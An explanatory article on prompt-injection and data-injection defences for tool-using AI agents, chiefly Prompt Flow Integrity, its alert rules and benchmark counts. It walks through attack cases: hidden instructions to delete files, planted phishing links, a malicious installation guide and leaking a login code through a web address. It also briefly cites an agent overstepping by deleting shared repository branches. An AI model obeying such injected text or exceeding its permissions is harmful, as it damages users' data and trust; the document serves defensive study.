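# Security alerts and user attention in tool-using AI agents

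## Tool-using agents, security alerts and limited user attention

An AI agent is a program that connects a large language model to tools, which are software functions that search the web, read a mailbox, edit files or run commands on a computer. The model picks the tools and the program runs them. Many of these tools act with the user's authority, so a misled agent can do real damage, and strangers can mislead it because they wrote much of what it reads. A common safeguard is the alert, a message that pauses the agent and asks the user to allow or refuse something. Product makers often call it a permission prompt. An agent that raises an alert before every action gives the user a chance to stop nearly any attack, but it also gives the user a great deal to read, and the alerts only work if the user reads them.

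### How an agent works

Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, describe the typical design of a tool-using agent. The agent keeps a running text called the context. At the start, it holds the user's request and a system prompt, in which the developer lists the available tools and tells the model how to behave. The agent software sends the whole context to the model, which returns either a final answer or a tool call. A tool call is a request to run one named tool with particular arguments. If the model returns a tool call, the software runs the tool, adds the call and its result to the context, and sends the whole context to the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer.

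A simple running example is the request "search the news and email a summary to Alice". On the first pass, the model receives the request and the list of tools, and returns a call to a web-search tool. The software runs the search and adds the articles to the context. On the second pass, the model also receives its earlier call and the articles, and returns a call to a mail tool with Alice's address as the recipient and a summary of the news as the body. The software sends the email. On the third pass, the model returns a short message to the user, which ends the job.

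That is two tool calls, but real tasks can run much longer. InfoQ (2026) describes the same loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and OpenAI notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before replying to a single user message.

### Untrusted data and privileged operations

The news task combines a source that outsiders can write to with an action taken in the user's name. Security researchers have a term for each.

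Untrusted data is data that an attacker could have written or altered. Web pages are the standard example. Nearly all news articles are harmless, but they still count as untrusted because the agent can't tell which ones are. Trusted data, for Kim and colleagues, includes the system prompt, the user's request, results from sources that the user or the tool's developer has vouched for, and whatever the model derives from these alone. A single tool result can contain both kinds. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, give the example of an email, whose sender field and message identifier are trusted because the mail service generates them, while the subject and body are untrusted because they come from whoever wrote the message.

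A privileged operation is an action that needs the user's authority, such as reading private files or sending mail from the user's account. Searching public news needs no such authority. If an article on the web influences what the user's account sends, its author has gained influence over an operation they have no right to perform, which is privilege escalation. Kim and colleagues trace the risk to a breach of the principle of least privilege, an old rule of computer security that gives each component only the access its job requires. By default, an agent can call any of its tools at any time, including right after reading a stranger's web page.

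### How outside text steers the agent

Developers train models to treat the articles as reading matter and take orders only from the user, with some success, but nothing in the design guarantees this behaviour. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why by comparing language models with databases. Attackers used to smuggle database commands into web forms. Programmers ended this by passing the form's contents to the database separately from the command, so that the database engine can never execute them. A language model receives instructions and data together in one sequence of text, and any part of that sequence can affect what it predicts next. In his example, a recruiter's program asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview.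 The model may comply. He doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this vulnerability, and calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a privileged helper that a less privileged outsider can talk into acting for him.

The CV is an example of prompt injection, an attack in which someone places instructions in the agent's data to make it do something the user did not ask for. In the news task, one of the articles might contain a hidden instruction to delete the user's files. If the agent also has a tool for running shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), the model may return a call that deletes them, even though the user asked only for a news summary.

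In data injection, the attacker plants false or harmful content without any instruction to the agent, and the agent uses it while doing exactly what the user asked. Here the article contains an invented story and a link to a page that steals passwords. The agent summarises the article, keeps the link, and emails both to Alice, who has good reason to trust a message from a friend. *SPA* (2026), a paper on a defence for agents that keep memory between requests, gives a more extreme example in which the agent makes the payment the user planned, but sends it to an account the attacker supplied.

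Kim and colleagues further divide data injection into unsafe data flows and unsafe control flows. In an unsafe data flow, untrusted data reaches the arguments of a privileged operation or the agent's final answer, as the bad link reaches the body of the mail. In an unsafe control flow, the agent treats untrusted data as instructions because the user's request calls for it. In their example, a user asks the agent to find a program's installation guide and follow it, and the search returns an attacker's guide whose seemingly ordinary steps install malware. The attacker doesn't need to hijack the agent, because the user has already told it to follow the guide.

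Choi and colleagues use a similar term more narrowly, and their notation makes the difference plain. Write *I* for the instructions, *D_T* for the trusted data, *D_U* for the untrusted data and *D_A* for what the attacker adds to it, with ∥ for "combined with". Prompt injection, which they call instruction injection, succeeds when the model's output is almost what it would have been had the attacker written part of the instructions:

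$$LLM(I, (D_T, D_U \| D_A)) \approx LLM(I \| D_A, (D_T, D_U))$$

Their "agent data injection" succeeds when the output is almost what it would have been had the attacker written part of the trusted data, for example the name of an email's sender:

$$LLM(I, (D_T, D_U \| D_A)) \approx LLM(I, (D_T \| D_A, D_U))$$

Both formulas describe a model that mistakes one kind of text for another, but the bad link in Alice's mail requires neither mistake. The model can correctly treat the article as a web page and still pass the link along, because the user asked for a summary of web pages. The broader definition of data injection used by Kim and colleagues also covers this case, which is harder to stop with defences that look for hidden commands, because the article doesn't contain any.

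### What an alert asks of the user

If the model doesn't enforce a boundary, something outside the model has to. David C recommends safeguards made of ordinary code that limit what the system can do, whatever the model outputs. An alert is only partly such a safeguard, because the agent software guarantees a pause before the tool call runs, which no text on a web page can override, but the user has to judge whether to allow the call.

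Anthropic, the company behind the coding agent Claude Code, shows a typical alert in its documentation, in which the agent asks to run a project's test suite. The alert gives a one-line description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command, `npm test`, and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The user can approve the command, approve it and not be asked again about commands of this form, approve it and let an automated reviewer decide from now on, or refuse. The second and third options also reduce the number of later alerts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a guide to building agents, recommends adding a signal of how hard the action is to undo, an expandable panel on why the agent wants to take it, and a button for editing the action before approving it. If the user does not respond, the agent should stay paused.

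A user responding to a security alert can err by allowing a harmful action, which can be irreversible, or by refusing a harmless one, which delays the task and sometimes prevents the agent from completing it.

Neither is easy to avoid in the news example. An alert before the mail goes out would presumably show Alice's correct address and the few paragraphs of news the user asked for. To catch the attack, the user must read the paragraphs and doubt the link. An alert that shows only the action leaves out the most useful fact, that the text came from an unknown website. The design of Kim and colleagues, which alerts only when untrusted data would gain a privilege, therefore also shows where the data came from.

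An agent may need to be paused even when no one is attacking it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four sources of harmful actions: an agent that goes beyond what the user would approve while trying to help, an honest mistake about how far an action's effects reach, prompt injection, and a model that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic says it does not currently see the last of these in practice. The company's internal log includes a case in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository. A user who sees an alert usually cannot tell which of the four caused it, but does not need to, because the remedy in each case is to refuse the action.

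### Why coding agents began by asking

Coding agents met this problem early because they can run shell commands, which can do almost anything the user's account can do, from listing a folder to wiping it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) described Claude Code as read-only by default, meaning that it asked before modifying anything or running a command, except for a few safe commands such as those that only print text. Anthropic's table of permissions sets the rules by type of tool. Editing files and running shell commands require approval, while reading and searching files do not. If the user answers "don't ask again", the answer lasts until the end of the session for edits, and permanently for a given command in a given project.

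This falls slightly short of every-call alerting, which raises an alert before each tool call. Kim and colleagues report that several real agent systems use that design. Reading changes nothing on the machine, so the agent can read freely and is checked only when it tries to act on what it has read. But reading a private file is itself a privileged operation, and a design that allows it without an alert relies on catching whatever the agent does with the contents.

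Asking a person also avoided the need to specify every permission in advance. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that users cannot do this, because new sub-goals arise during a task. A fixed rule cannot settle many of these cases either. For example, whether it is safe to delete all the temporary files in a project folder depends on how the user works with that project, which the user knows. Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 agents in commercial or public use as of April 2026 and found that 15 of them asked for approval while running.

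Wang and colleagues estimate that one request to reorganise a program's login code can interrupt the user with dozens of alerts. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls the original defaults "purposefully conservative" and acknowledges that users could not start a large task and walk away. Under the plan set out in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on several of the company's subscriptions have sent actions to an automated reviewer by default since 14 August 2026. The reviewer is a model that approves or blocks actions in place of the user. An update of 22 October extended the change to most of Anthropic's Claude apps. The company still advises users to review actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to live systems.

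### Number of alerts, coverage and catch rate

Comparing alert designs requires three measures. The number of alerts, in total or per task, measures the burden on the user. Coverage is the share of attacks for which the design raises an alert before harm is done. The catch rate is the share of dangerous requests that the reviewer, human or automated, refuses. Researchers can measure the first two automatically by running software against a set of test tasks and planted attacks, but they need human participants to measure the catch rate of human review.

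Coverage and catch rate multiply. If each attack raises at most one alert, and the catch rate holds for those alerts, then

$$\text{share of attacks stopped} = \text{coverage} \times \text{catch rate}$$

Every-call alerting covers every attack that acts through a tool call, but it protects few users if the catch rate, the share of those attacks that users refuse, is near zero. In a hypothetical case where 100 attacks raise 100 alerts and the user refuses two, the other 98 attacks go through.

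Much of the published work reports coverage as security, which makes the two easy to confuse. Kim and colleagues, for example, count an attack as failed once the agent warns the user, "since the user may decide not to proceed". This is a fair way to compare software, but their attack figures would be the same even if every user chose to proceed after every warning.

A reviewer who refuses every request has a catch rate of 100 per cent but gets no work done. The catch rate is therefore informative only alongside the rate at which the same reviewer refuses harmless requests.

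The three quantities become dependent when people pay less attention to each alert as alerts accumulate, which is called alert fatigue. Anthropic calls it approval fatigue, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes its end state as users who approve by reflex, without reading. Where fatigue occurs, more alerts lower the catch rate, so a design with fewer alerts could stop more attacks at the same coverage, or even at somewhat lower coverage.

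Fatigue is a decline in attention, so the term is narrower than inattention in general. Someone who approves everything from the first alert onwards is not fatigued. Kim and colleagues suggest that users of their own system may instead approve blindly for convenience, or may lack the expertise to judge what the alert tells them. Reducing the number of alerts helps a tired user, but it won't help a user who cannot tell a safe shell command from a dangerous one unless the remaining alerts also explain more.

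## How Prompt Flow Integrity raises alerts only at privilege escalation

Kim and colleagues, at Seoul National University, designed Prompt Flow Integrity to raise fewer, more informative alerts than an agent that asks about everything. It uses information-flow control, an established technique in computer security. The software labels each piece of data, carries the labels through every step, and checks them before a tool runs. This is difficult with language models because once a stranger's article enters the context, it can affect anything the model does afterwards, and the software has to ask the user about nearly every action. Prompt Flow Integrity avoids this by keeping the article out of the context of any agent that could do serious damage with it.

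The code is public. The paper appeared as a preprint in March 2025, and Choi (2025), one of its two lead authors, still listed it as a preprint that October.

### Two agents with different privileges

Prompt Flow Integrity splits the agent in two. A trusted agent takes the user's request, plans the work and calls the tools, and its context holds only trusted data. An untrusted agent reads untrusted material, such as web pages and strangers' emails, and extracts whatever the trusted agent needs.

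Each agent holds an access token that determines what it may do in a service such as Google Drive. The trusted agent's token is privileged and covers everything the user has allowed the agent to do. The untrusted agent's token covers nothing by default, but a developer can add harmless abilities, such as searching the web, using a calculator or reading one shared folder. The tools enforce these limits in ordinary code, so if instructions on a web page lead the untrusted agent to try to send an email, the mail tool will reject its token.

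The software starts a fresh untrusted agent for each job. That agent receives the data to process and a form to fill in, but does not see the user's request or private files. The form can still leak a little private information, because the trusted agent chooses its field names. A field called "side effects of Alice's medication", for example, would reveal that Alice takes medication. Kim and colleagues accept this risk as minor, since the trusted agent writes the form without having read anything an attacker wrote.

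### Data IDs and the three things an agent can do with them

The trusted agent has to handle the untrusted agent's results without reading them. When a tool returns untrusted data, the software stores it in a separate table and puts only a data ID, such as #DATA0, into the trusted agent's context. One tool result can contain both trusted and untrusted data, so a list of three calendar events might show two in full and replace the third's title with #DATA0 and its description with #DATA1.

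Kim and colleagues illustrate the design with a user who wants the date and location of a conference sent by email. The search returns a web address, which becomes #DATA0, and the text of the page, which becomes #DATA1. The trusted agent can now do three things:

- **Refer to the data.** It writes #DATA0 into the email, and the software substitutes the real address when the mail tool runs.
- **Hand the data to the untrusted agent.** It sends #DATA1 with a form that asks for a date and a location. The untrusted agent reads the page and fills in the form, and the answers come back as #DATA2 and #DATA3.
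- **Turn the data into a prompt.** It requests an answer of the type "prompt". If the user agrees, the software places the actual text in the trusted agent's context and treats it as trusted from then on.

The last operation is risky, but an agent that could never act on what it found online would be of limited use. The trusted agent is instructed to request a prompt whenever it has to follow directions in the data or choose its next step based on what the data contains. Many ordinary requests require this. For example, "Book the hotel if the reviews are good" makes the booking depend on strangers' reviews, and the trusted agent cannot read even a yes or no from the untrusted agent, because the answer comes back as a data ID. An earlier design, f-secure LLM, also replaces untrusted data with references but doesn't let that data influence the plan, so it cannot do such tasks.

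Current models have trouble using data IDs correctly. Invalid use of an ID accounted for more than half of the failures that Kim and colleagues examined, which were tasks that an ordinary agent completed and theirs did not.

### The two alert rules

One rule, DataGuard, covers unsafe data flows. It checks every tool call the trusted agent makes, and raises an alert if an argument contains a data ID and the untrusted agent may not perform the operation itself. For a tool call *c*, with *Allowed(T_U)* as the set of operations that the untrusted agent's token permits:

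$$\text{alert}(c) \iff (c \text{ contains a data ID}) \wedge (c \notin Allowed(T_U))$$

The condition about the token restricts alerts to privilege escalation. If the untrusted agent could have fetched a web page itself, an attacker gains no privilege when the trusted agent fetches it. DataGuard also checks the final answer and raises an alert if it contains any data ID, because the untrusted agent lacks the privilege of addressing the user.

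The other rule, CtrlGuard, covers unsafe control flows. It checks the untrusted agent's response and raises an alert if the response contains untrusted data of type "prompt".

For both rules, the software checks for an ID, a permission or a type instead of relying on a model to judge whether text looks dangerous. A cleverly worded web page has no effect on these checks.

The rule for final answers applies even when the user only wants to read the answer. A user who asks for a summary of today's news, without asking the agent to email it to anyone, still gets an alert before reading it if the news comes from an untrusted site, because a false story in the answer can do harm by itself.

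### The news task, step by step

Here is the news request again, with the article that puts a false story and a bad link in the email to Alice. The ID numbers are illustrative.

1. The trusted agent calls the web-search tool. The search terms come from the user's request and contain no data ID, so there is no alert.
2. The search returns the article. The software stores it and shows the trusted agent only #DATA0.
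3. The trusted agent hands #DATA0 to an untrusted agent and asks for a summary as plain text.
4. The untrusted agent reads the article and writes a summary that includes the link. The summary comes back as #DATA1.
5. The trusted agent calls the mail tool with Alice's address and #DATA1 as the body. The untrusted agent has no right to send mail, so DataGuard raises an alert.
6. The user sees the summary, its origin and the link, and refuses. The software does not send the email.

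A system that alerts on every tool call would also have paused at the search, so Prompt Flow Integrity raises one fewer alert here. That difference disappears if the agent repeats the summary in its final answer. The reduction is larger for tasks with more searching and reading.

The user sees no alert if they have marked their calendar as trusted and ask the agent to read their schedule and send it to Alice. The schedule goes directly into the trusted agent's context as readable text, so the call to the mail tool contains no data ID. No attacker influenced the email, so under this design the user doesn't need to approve it.

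But the user also loses a chance to catch ordinary mistakes. If the model picks the wrong Alice from the address book, it sends the schedule to the wrong person without an alert, whereas a system that alerts on every call would have paused first. Prompt Flow Integrity excludes hallucination from its scope, so it isn't meant to catch such mistakes. Of the four sources of harmful actions that Anthropic lists, the design addresses only the one that involves an attacker.

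When the user asks the agent to follow an installation guide from the web, the guide arrives as a data ID. The trusted agent needs to act on the guide's steps, so it requests them as a prompt, and CtrlGuard asks whether the user fully trusts the text. If the user refuses, the installation stops. If the user approves, the guide enters the trusted agent's context as trusted data, and the shell commands the agent writes from it contain no data IDs, so DataGuard does not pause at any of them. One approval covers the whole installation, including any hidden instruction the user overlooked in the guide, whereas every-call alerting would have shown each command separately. This alert deserves far more care than one about a single email, though the user answers both by approving or refusing.

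### What an alert shows

Each alert shows the user the source of the data, its destination and the type of flow. The source includes the text itself, the tool call that fetched it and, where the tool's developer has provided for it, details such as the web origin or the owner of a file. The destination is a particular tool argument or a place in the final answer. The flow type shows whether the agent will pass the text along or act on it.

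Ordinary code records the attributes when the data arrives, so they do not depend on the model's later interpretation of that data. This gives the user a reason to believe them. In the commercial coding agents that Choi and colleagues attacked, the approval message could repeat the agent's mistaken account of where a suggestion came from, which made a harmful action look reasonable.

The attributes are less useful when sources mix. The software treats everything an untrusted agent read as a possible influence on its answer, so a summary of five articles carries the attributes of all five. This is the safe approach, but the user sees five web addresses and can't tell which one supplied the odd link. The alert also describes the movement of data without explaining the consequences. *AOHP* (2026), a design that builds agent controls into a device's operating system, can explain a request by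 its source, purpose, destination and later effect. For the installation guide, stating the effect ("the agent will run commands from this page with full access to your files") would probably help a non-expert more than the label "control flow".

### How the policy sets the number of alerts

The rules use labels that a policy assigns. One part of the policy specifies which sources are trusted, and the other specifies which operations the untrusted agent's token permits.

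The default policy treats every tool result as untrusted and gives the untrusted agent no tools. Every tool result therefore becomes a data ID and every tool counts as privileged, so each call that reuses an earlier result raises an alert, even if it only opens a page whose address came from a search. The calendar task, which ran without interruption above, now needs approval. Calls that use only the user's own words still pass, so the policy alerts on slightly fewer calls than one that alerts on all of them, but the rule for final answers adds further alerts. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such a strict policy would cause frequent alerts and make the agent much less usable.

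To reduce alerts, tool developers can label their results as trusted, untrusted or transparent. A transparent tool's output inherits the label of its input. Developers can also declare which operations are harmless enough for the untrusted agent. Kim and colleagues imagine a central store that reviews these settings, much as app stores review apps. Such a review would matter because developers can make their products interrupt users less by labeling too much as trusted.

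For their own tests, they went through 75 tools and wrote the policy by hand. These are its main settings:

| Area | Sources the policy trusts | What the untrusted agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Email | The user's address, the company's domain, a list of chosen senders | Nothing |
| Cloud drive | Private files | Read public files |
| Banking | The user's own transactions | Nothing |
| Work chat | Named colleagues, one bot, private channels | Nothing |
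| Web | All .gov and .edu sites, the BBC, *The New York Times*, two sites chosen by the user | Fetch pages |
| Shell | Private files and system data | Run commands in a sandbox |

Under this policy, Prompt Flow Integrity reports about 64 per cent fewer alerts than alerting on every call, on a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks. The same software would give a different number under a different policy. If the news in the example had come from the BBC, there would have been no alert.

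A developer can change the policy to reduce alerts by giving the untrusted agent another tool or by trusting another source, but the risks differ. An attacker who takes over the untrusted agent can use the added tool but remains limited to what the agent's token allows. Text from a newly trusted source goes directly to the agent that can do everything.

### In what sense there are no false alerts

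Kim and colleagues claim that their alerts produce no false positives and no false negatives. Both claims are true in a limited sense.

They define a false positive as an alert about data that is not untrusted, or about an operation that is not privileged. Write *U* for "the policy labels the source untrusted" and *P* for "the policy makes the operation privileged". Treating a prompt conversion as a privileged operation, the software raises an alert exactly when *U* and *P* both hold, so a false positive would require

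$$(U \wedge P) \wedge \neg(U \wedge P)$$

which is a contradiction. The zero follows from the definition, and would stay at zero if every alert in a year concerned an honest newspaper article.

The share of alerts that concern harmful data matters to the user, and it depends on how common attacks are. If one article in a thousand contained a planted link, and the user emailed a summary of each article separately, 999 of every 1,000 alerts would interrupt a harmless email, even though every alert would be correct under the rule. A user who learned from this that the right answer is almost always "yes" would be poorly prepared for the one harmful email.

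The rule also leaves ambiguous cases to whoever writes the policy. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a survey of agent security by Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), attributes the false positives of input filters partly to inaccurate detection, but more to the lack of a clear boundary between secure and insecure data. Prompt Flow Integrity has a clear boundary because the policy writer draws it in advance. Some ambiguous cases cannot be settled by deciding whether to trust a source. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that separating data from instructions misses attacks that manipulate the context and hinders behaviour that suits the context. They would judge a flow of information by the norms of its setting. Emailing a friend gossip from a web forum is normal, and including it in an emailed letter to shareholders is not,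 but DataGuard treats the two emails alike.

There is more evidence for the claim about false negatives. By design, untrusted text can reach the trusted agent only as a data ID or with the user's approval. Kim and colleagues searched the logs of their security tests for raw untrusted text that had got in any other way and found none. This is a fair test of whether the software tracks labelled data correctly, but it assumes the labels are right, and under their own policy they can be wrong. The policy labels every .edu site as trusted, although many universities host pages that students write. It also labels all mail from the company's domain as trusted, although employees forward messages from strangers. Text from these sources reaches the trusted agent without a data ID, and neither rule applies to it. In later work, Choi and colleagues, a team with the same two lead authors, conclude that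 this kind of tracking needs correct labels and a fine-grained policy, and that such policies are hard to write.

The labels also record trust but not secrecy. An email with a login code, from a sender who isn't on the list, is both untrusted and private. Suppose the trusted agent hands one untrusted agent a batch of such emails that includes an attacker's message. Under the test policy, the untrusted agent may fetch web pages, and a web address can carry information to whoever runs the site. The attacker's message could contain an instruction to fetch an address that includes the login code. Neither rule would raise an alert, because the untrusted agent is allowed to fetch pages. The survey by Kim and colleagues accordingly groups Prompt Flow Integrity with designs that protect the integrity of an agent's decisions, and lists other designs for protecting secrets. *PerMIT* (2026), which protects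 agents with long-term memory, guards against this leak by requiring a confirmation even when a value derived from untrusted data would enter a web address or a search query. As a result, everyday searching requires more confirmations.

An attacker who can make a query fail can slightly influence what the trusted agent does next without sending it any text. When the untrusted agent cannot answer a query, it reports a failure, and the trusted agent reacts to that report. In the shell tasks, the trusted agent tried further commands, though an attacker could not choose them.

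### What Trust Always does over time

When an alert appears, the user can choose Trust Once, Trust Always or Trust Never. The software stores the choice and uses it to classify later data with the same attributes.

Choosing Trust Always stops the alerts for a source and also lets the trusted agent read the source's text directly instead of receiving a data ID. In the news task, the user answers a question about one summary in one email. If the answer is Trust Always, the website's text, including any hidden instructions, can from then on reach the agent that holds every privilege. The split between the two agents would otherwise have kept those instructions away from it. The user may have meant only that the site's news is reliable enough to forward. A summary also carries the attributes of everything the untrusted agent read, so choosing Trust Always for a summary of articles from five websites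 would, on a plain reading of the design, mark all five as trusted.

The effect accumulates. For attacks through labelled sources, coverage at time *t* is at most

$$\text{coverage}(t) = 1 - \text{share of attacks from sources trusted at time } t$$

If the mix of attacks stays constant, each use of Trust Always can lower this figure or leave it unchanged, and only revoking a permission can raise it. A site that deserved trust in January may have a new owner or a hacked server by June, but it keeps its trusted label. The option is also most tempting to users who are tired of alerts. Kim and colleagues did not test these choices with people, so there is no estimate of how quickly coverage would fall.

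Coding agents offer a similar shortcut, but usually for a particular action, as when Claude Code stops asking about a given command in a given project. Trust Always applies to a source, whatever the action. *PerMIT* uses a much narrower approval, in which the user approves one exact value for one exact tool. The paper discloses, however, that in the basic version a value the user has approved once can later enter search queries and web addresses without a new confirmation. An optional setting prevents this by asking again for each combination of value and tool.

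### What the design blocks without asking the user

The zero attack rate that Kim and colleagues report combines two kinds of protection. Separating the agents and their tokens works whether or not the user pays attention. The alerts protect only a user who refuses the right ones. The difference shows up with a user who approves everything:

| Attack | Protection | Outcome if the user approves everything |
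|---|---|---|
| An article tells the agent to delete the user's files | Separate agents and tokens | Still blocked |
| An article plants a bad link in the email to Alice | DataGuard alert | Alice receives the link |
| An article plants a false story in the final answer | DataGuard alert | The user reads the story |
| An installation guide contains malware | CtrlGuard alert | The agent can install it |
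| A source with Trust Always sends hidden instructions | The model's own training | The same, since there is no alert |

Prompt Flow Integrity protects against hidden instructions only while the attacker's text stays out of the trusted agent's context. The user can let that text in by approving a prompt or choosing Trust Always.

Kim and colleagues came close to measuring the two kinds of protection separately. To compare their design with f-secure LLM, they recreated that system by switching off prompt conversion and both alert rules in their own software, leaving the separate agents and data IDs in place. This reduced version stopped prompt injection but not data injection, while the full version stopped both. The full version's advantage against planted links and false stories therefore comes from its alerts, and depends on the assumption that the user would refuse each one.

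## Benchmark counts of alerts in four agent designs

To find out how many interruptions their rules save, Kim and colleagues counted the alerts raised by four agent designs on the same tasks. One design never alerts, one alerts before every tool call, and the other two are Prompt Flow Integrity and IsolateGPT, an earlier design that keeps an agent's applications apart from each other. On office, banking and travel tasks, Prompt Flow Integrity raised 144 alerts and every-call alerting raised 399. Kim and colleagues report that no tasks were successfully attacked under either design. The alert counts can be taken roughly at face value, but the attack results need more care because they depend on assumed answers to the alerts, which no user actually gave.

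### The tasks and the attacks

Most of the tasks come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office workspace (email, calendar and cloud storage), a bank account, a travel-booking service and the team-chat program Slack. A typical task in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) is to summarise unread emails and forward the summary to a team leader. The benchmark puts hostile text where outsiders' words would normally appear, such as the body of an email. Once the agent has finished, ordinary code, rather than a model, checks the simulated mailbox or account to see whether the attack worked.

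*AgentDojo* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, lists 97 user tasks and 629 security tests. Kim and colleagues count 609 tests, perhaps because they used another version. Those tests focus on prompt injection, so Kim and colleagues added 97 that use data injection, in which the planted text is a phishing link or a false statement. They also changed 10 of the user tasks to make the agent rely on data an attacker could alter. For example, some travel tasks that had used ratings, which are hard to manipulate, now use customer reviews.

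The remaining tasks involve shell commands. *AgentBench* (2023) tests agents in eight environments, including an operating system. According to *UProp* (2025), the operating system part has 144 test questions, such as how many users have no home directory. Kim and colleagues used 19 tasks, but only 5 come from the original benchmark. They wrote the other 14 with help from ChatGPT.

AgentBench includes no attacks, so this evaluation adds an invented scenario set on a phone. The assistant can open the user's private directory and a shared directory that every app can use. The attacker controls an app that can reach only the shared directory, and plants text there in file names, file contents and directory names. The attack succeeds if the assistant reads this text and then opens private files, damages system settings or misleads the user in its answer. All 19 tasks involve reading file names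 or contents, because otherwise the attacker would have no way to influence the assistant. The attack rates on this benchmark therefore describe tasks exposed to attack, and the rate for everyday shell work would presumably be lower.

### How IsolateGPT decides when to ask

The agent without alerts is a standard agent in which a single model reads everything and can call every tool. The agent with every-call alerting is the same, except that it pauses before each call. Kim and colleagues cite two products that work this way, the email program Shortwave and the terminal program Warp.

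*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) addresses a different risk, that the apps themselves may be hostile. Wu, Roesner and colleagues built two ride-hailing apps, one of which instructed the model to add $10 to the other's fares. An ordinary assistant, whose model read both apps' instructions together, followed that instruction. In IsolateGPT, each app runs in a separate process with its own instance of the model, and apps can exchange messages only through a central hub. The hub draws up a plan from the user's request before any app runs. If an app later requests help that isn't in the plan, the permission request includes a warning.

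Kim and colleagues rebuilt this design in their own software for the comparison. Their version treated tools of the same kind, such as all the email tools, as one application, and raised an alert when the agent made a cross-application call that was not in the plan.

An attack inside one application never triggers this rule. If a message in the user's inbox tells the agent to forward a private email to a stranger, no call crosses a boundary, because the email application handles both reading and sending. The rule also misses data injection, because it checks only whether a call was planned, not what text it contains. In the news task, the user asked for a search and an email, so the plan includes both applications, and the bad link travels from the search to the email in a planned call.

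Wu and colleagues state that attacks within a single app are outside their scope. They aim to stop a compromised email app from reaching the user's cloud drive, but don't claim to protect the email app from the emails it reads. Part of IsolateGPT's poor score in the comparison therefore comes from attacks it wasn't designed to stop.

The rebuilt version also requests consent in far fewer situations than the original. The original requires consent for any irreversible action, such as sending an email or making a purchase, even if the action was planned and the user has given the apps permanent permission to work together. It would have paused before the email to Alice. It also requests permission at up to three points when apps exchange messages, and when data is sent to a remote server. To limit fatigue, it lets users grant these permissions for a session or permanently. The original would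 almost certainly have raised more alerts than the rebuilt version did, and it would have been credited with stopping more attacks under Kim and colleagues' scoring.

### The counts

The attacked task rate is the share of tasks in which an attack succeeded, whether or not the agent also finished the user's task. These are the full results:

| Benchmark | Design | Alerts | Alerts per task | Reduction against every-call alerting | Attacked task rate |
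|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Every-call alerting | 399 | 4.11 | 0% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Prompt Flow Integrity | 144 | 1.49 | 63.91% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | IsolateGPT (rebuilt) | 4 | 0.04 | 99.00% | 72.16% |
| AgentDojo | No alerts | 0 | 0 | 100% | 81.44% |
| AgentBench OS | Every-call alerting | 35 | 1.84 | 0% | 0% |
| AgentBench OS | Prompt Flow Integrity | 20 | 1.05 | 42.86% | 0% |
| AgentBench OS | IsolateGPT (rebuilt) | 5 | 0.26 | 85.71% | 84.21% |
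| AgentBench OS | No alerts | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The reductions compare the totals:

$$1 - \frac{144}{399} = 63.91\% \qquad\qquad 1 - \frac{20}{35} = 42.86\%$$

Dividing each alert total by its average per task gives the number of tasks. For every-call alerting, this is about 97 for AgentDojo (399 / 4.11) and about 19 for the shell tasks (35 / 1.84), which agrees with the paper's appendix. (144 / 97 is 1.48, so the printed 1.49 is slightly off.) Multiplying the attack rates by these task counts shows that attacks succeeded against the agent without alerts in 79 of 97 AgentDojo tasks and all 19 shell tasks, and against IsolateGPT in 70 and 16.

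The attacked task rate is a strict measure because AgentDojo makes about six prompt injection attempts per task, and a task counts as attacked if any of them succeeds. With no alerts, 39.41 per cent of individual attempts succeeded, but 73.20 per cent of tasks had at least one successful attempt. This strictness suits security work because an attacker can keep trying.

The alert counts and the attack rates probably come from different runs. The alerts are averaged over 97 tasks, which fits a single pass through the benchmark, while the attack rates are based on 609 prompt injection attempts and 97 data injection attempts. A particular alert in the table therefore can't be matched to a particular attack. If the alerts were counted in a run without attacks, the correct answer to all 144 alerts was "yes".

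Prompt Flow Integrity checks the final answer as well as the tool calls, while every-call alerting checks only the calls. The paper doesn't break the alerts down by type, but each task has one final answer, so up to 19 of the 20 alerts on the shell tasks could concern final answers. If every-call alerting also paused at final answers, its totals would rise to 496 and 54, and the reductions would become 71 and 63 per cent. The published percentages therefore understate the reduction for a user who wants both designs to check the same things. For a user who doesn't want to approve an answer before reading it, some of the 144 alerts are an extra burden.

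### When an alert counts as a prevented attack

Kim and colleagues count an attack as failed once it raises an alert. Hostile data reaches the agent through a tool call, so a design that alerts on every call has zero successful attacks by definition. The underlying agent is the same one that attacks succeeded against in 79 of 97 tasks. A user who approved every request would have the same protection as with the no-alert design.

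Even a careful user could do little to stop some attacks. If the user asks only for a summary of the news, an agent that alerts on every call pauses for approval once, before the web search. The agent hasn't retrieved the false story yet, so the user can't inspect it, and the agent doesn't pause again before putting the story in its answer. The user could prevent the attack only by refusing the search, which means not using the agent. The benchmark counts misleading final answers as attacks, so the published zero presumably includes cases like this one.

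Taken literally, the scoring rule would also give a useless design a good score. An agent could ask "This task may involve unsafe data. Continue?" at the start of every task and take no other security measures. It would raise 97 alerts on AgentDojo, a third fewer than Prompt Flow Integrity, and have an attacked task rate of zero. A better rule would credit an alert only if it came before the harm and showed the user something that distinguished the attack from ordinary work. Prompt Flow Integrity would score well under this rule, since its alerts show the text and its source when the agent is about to use them.

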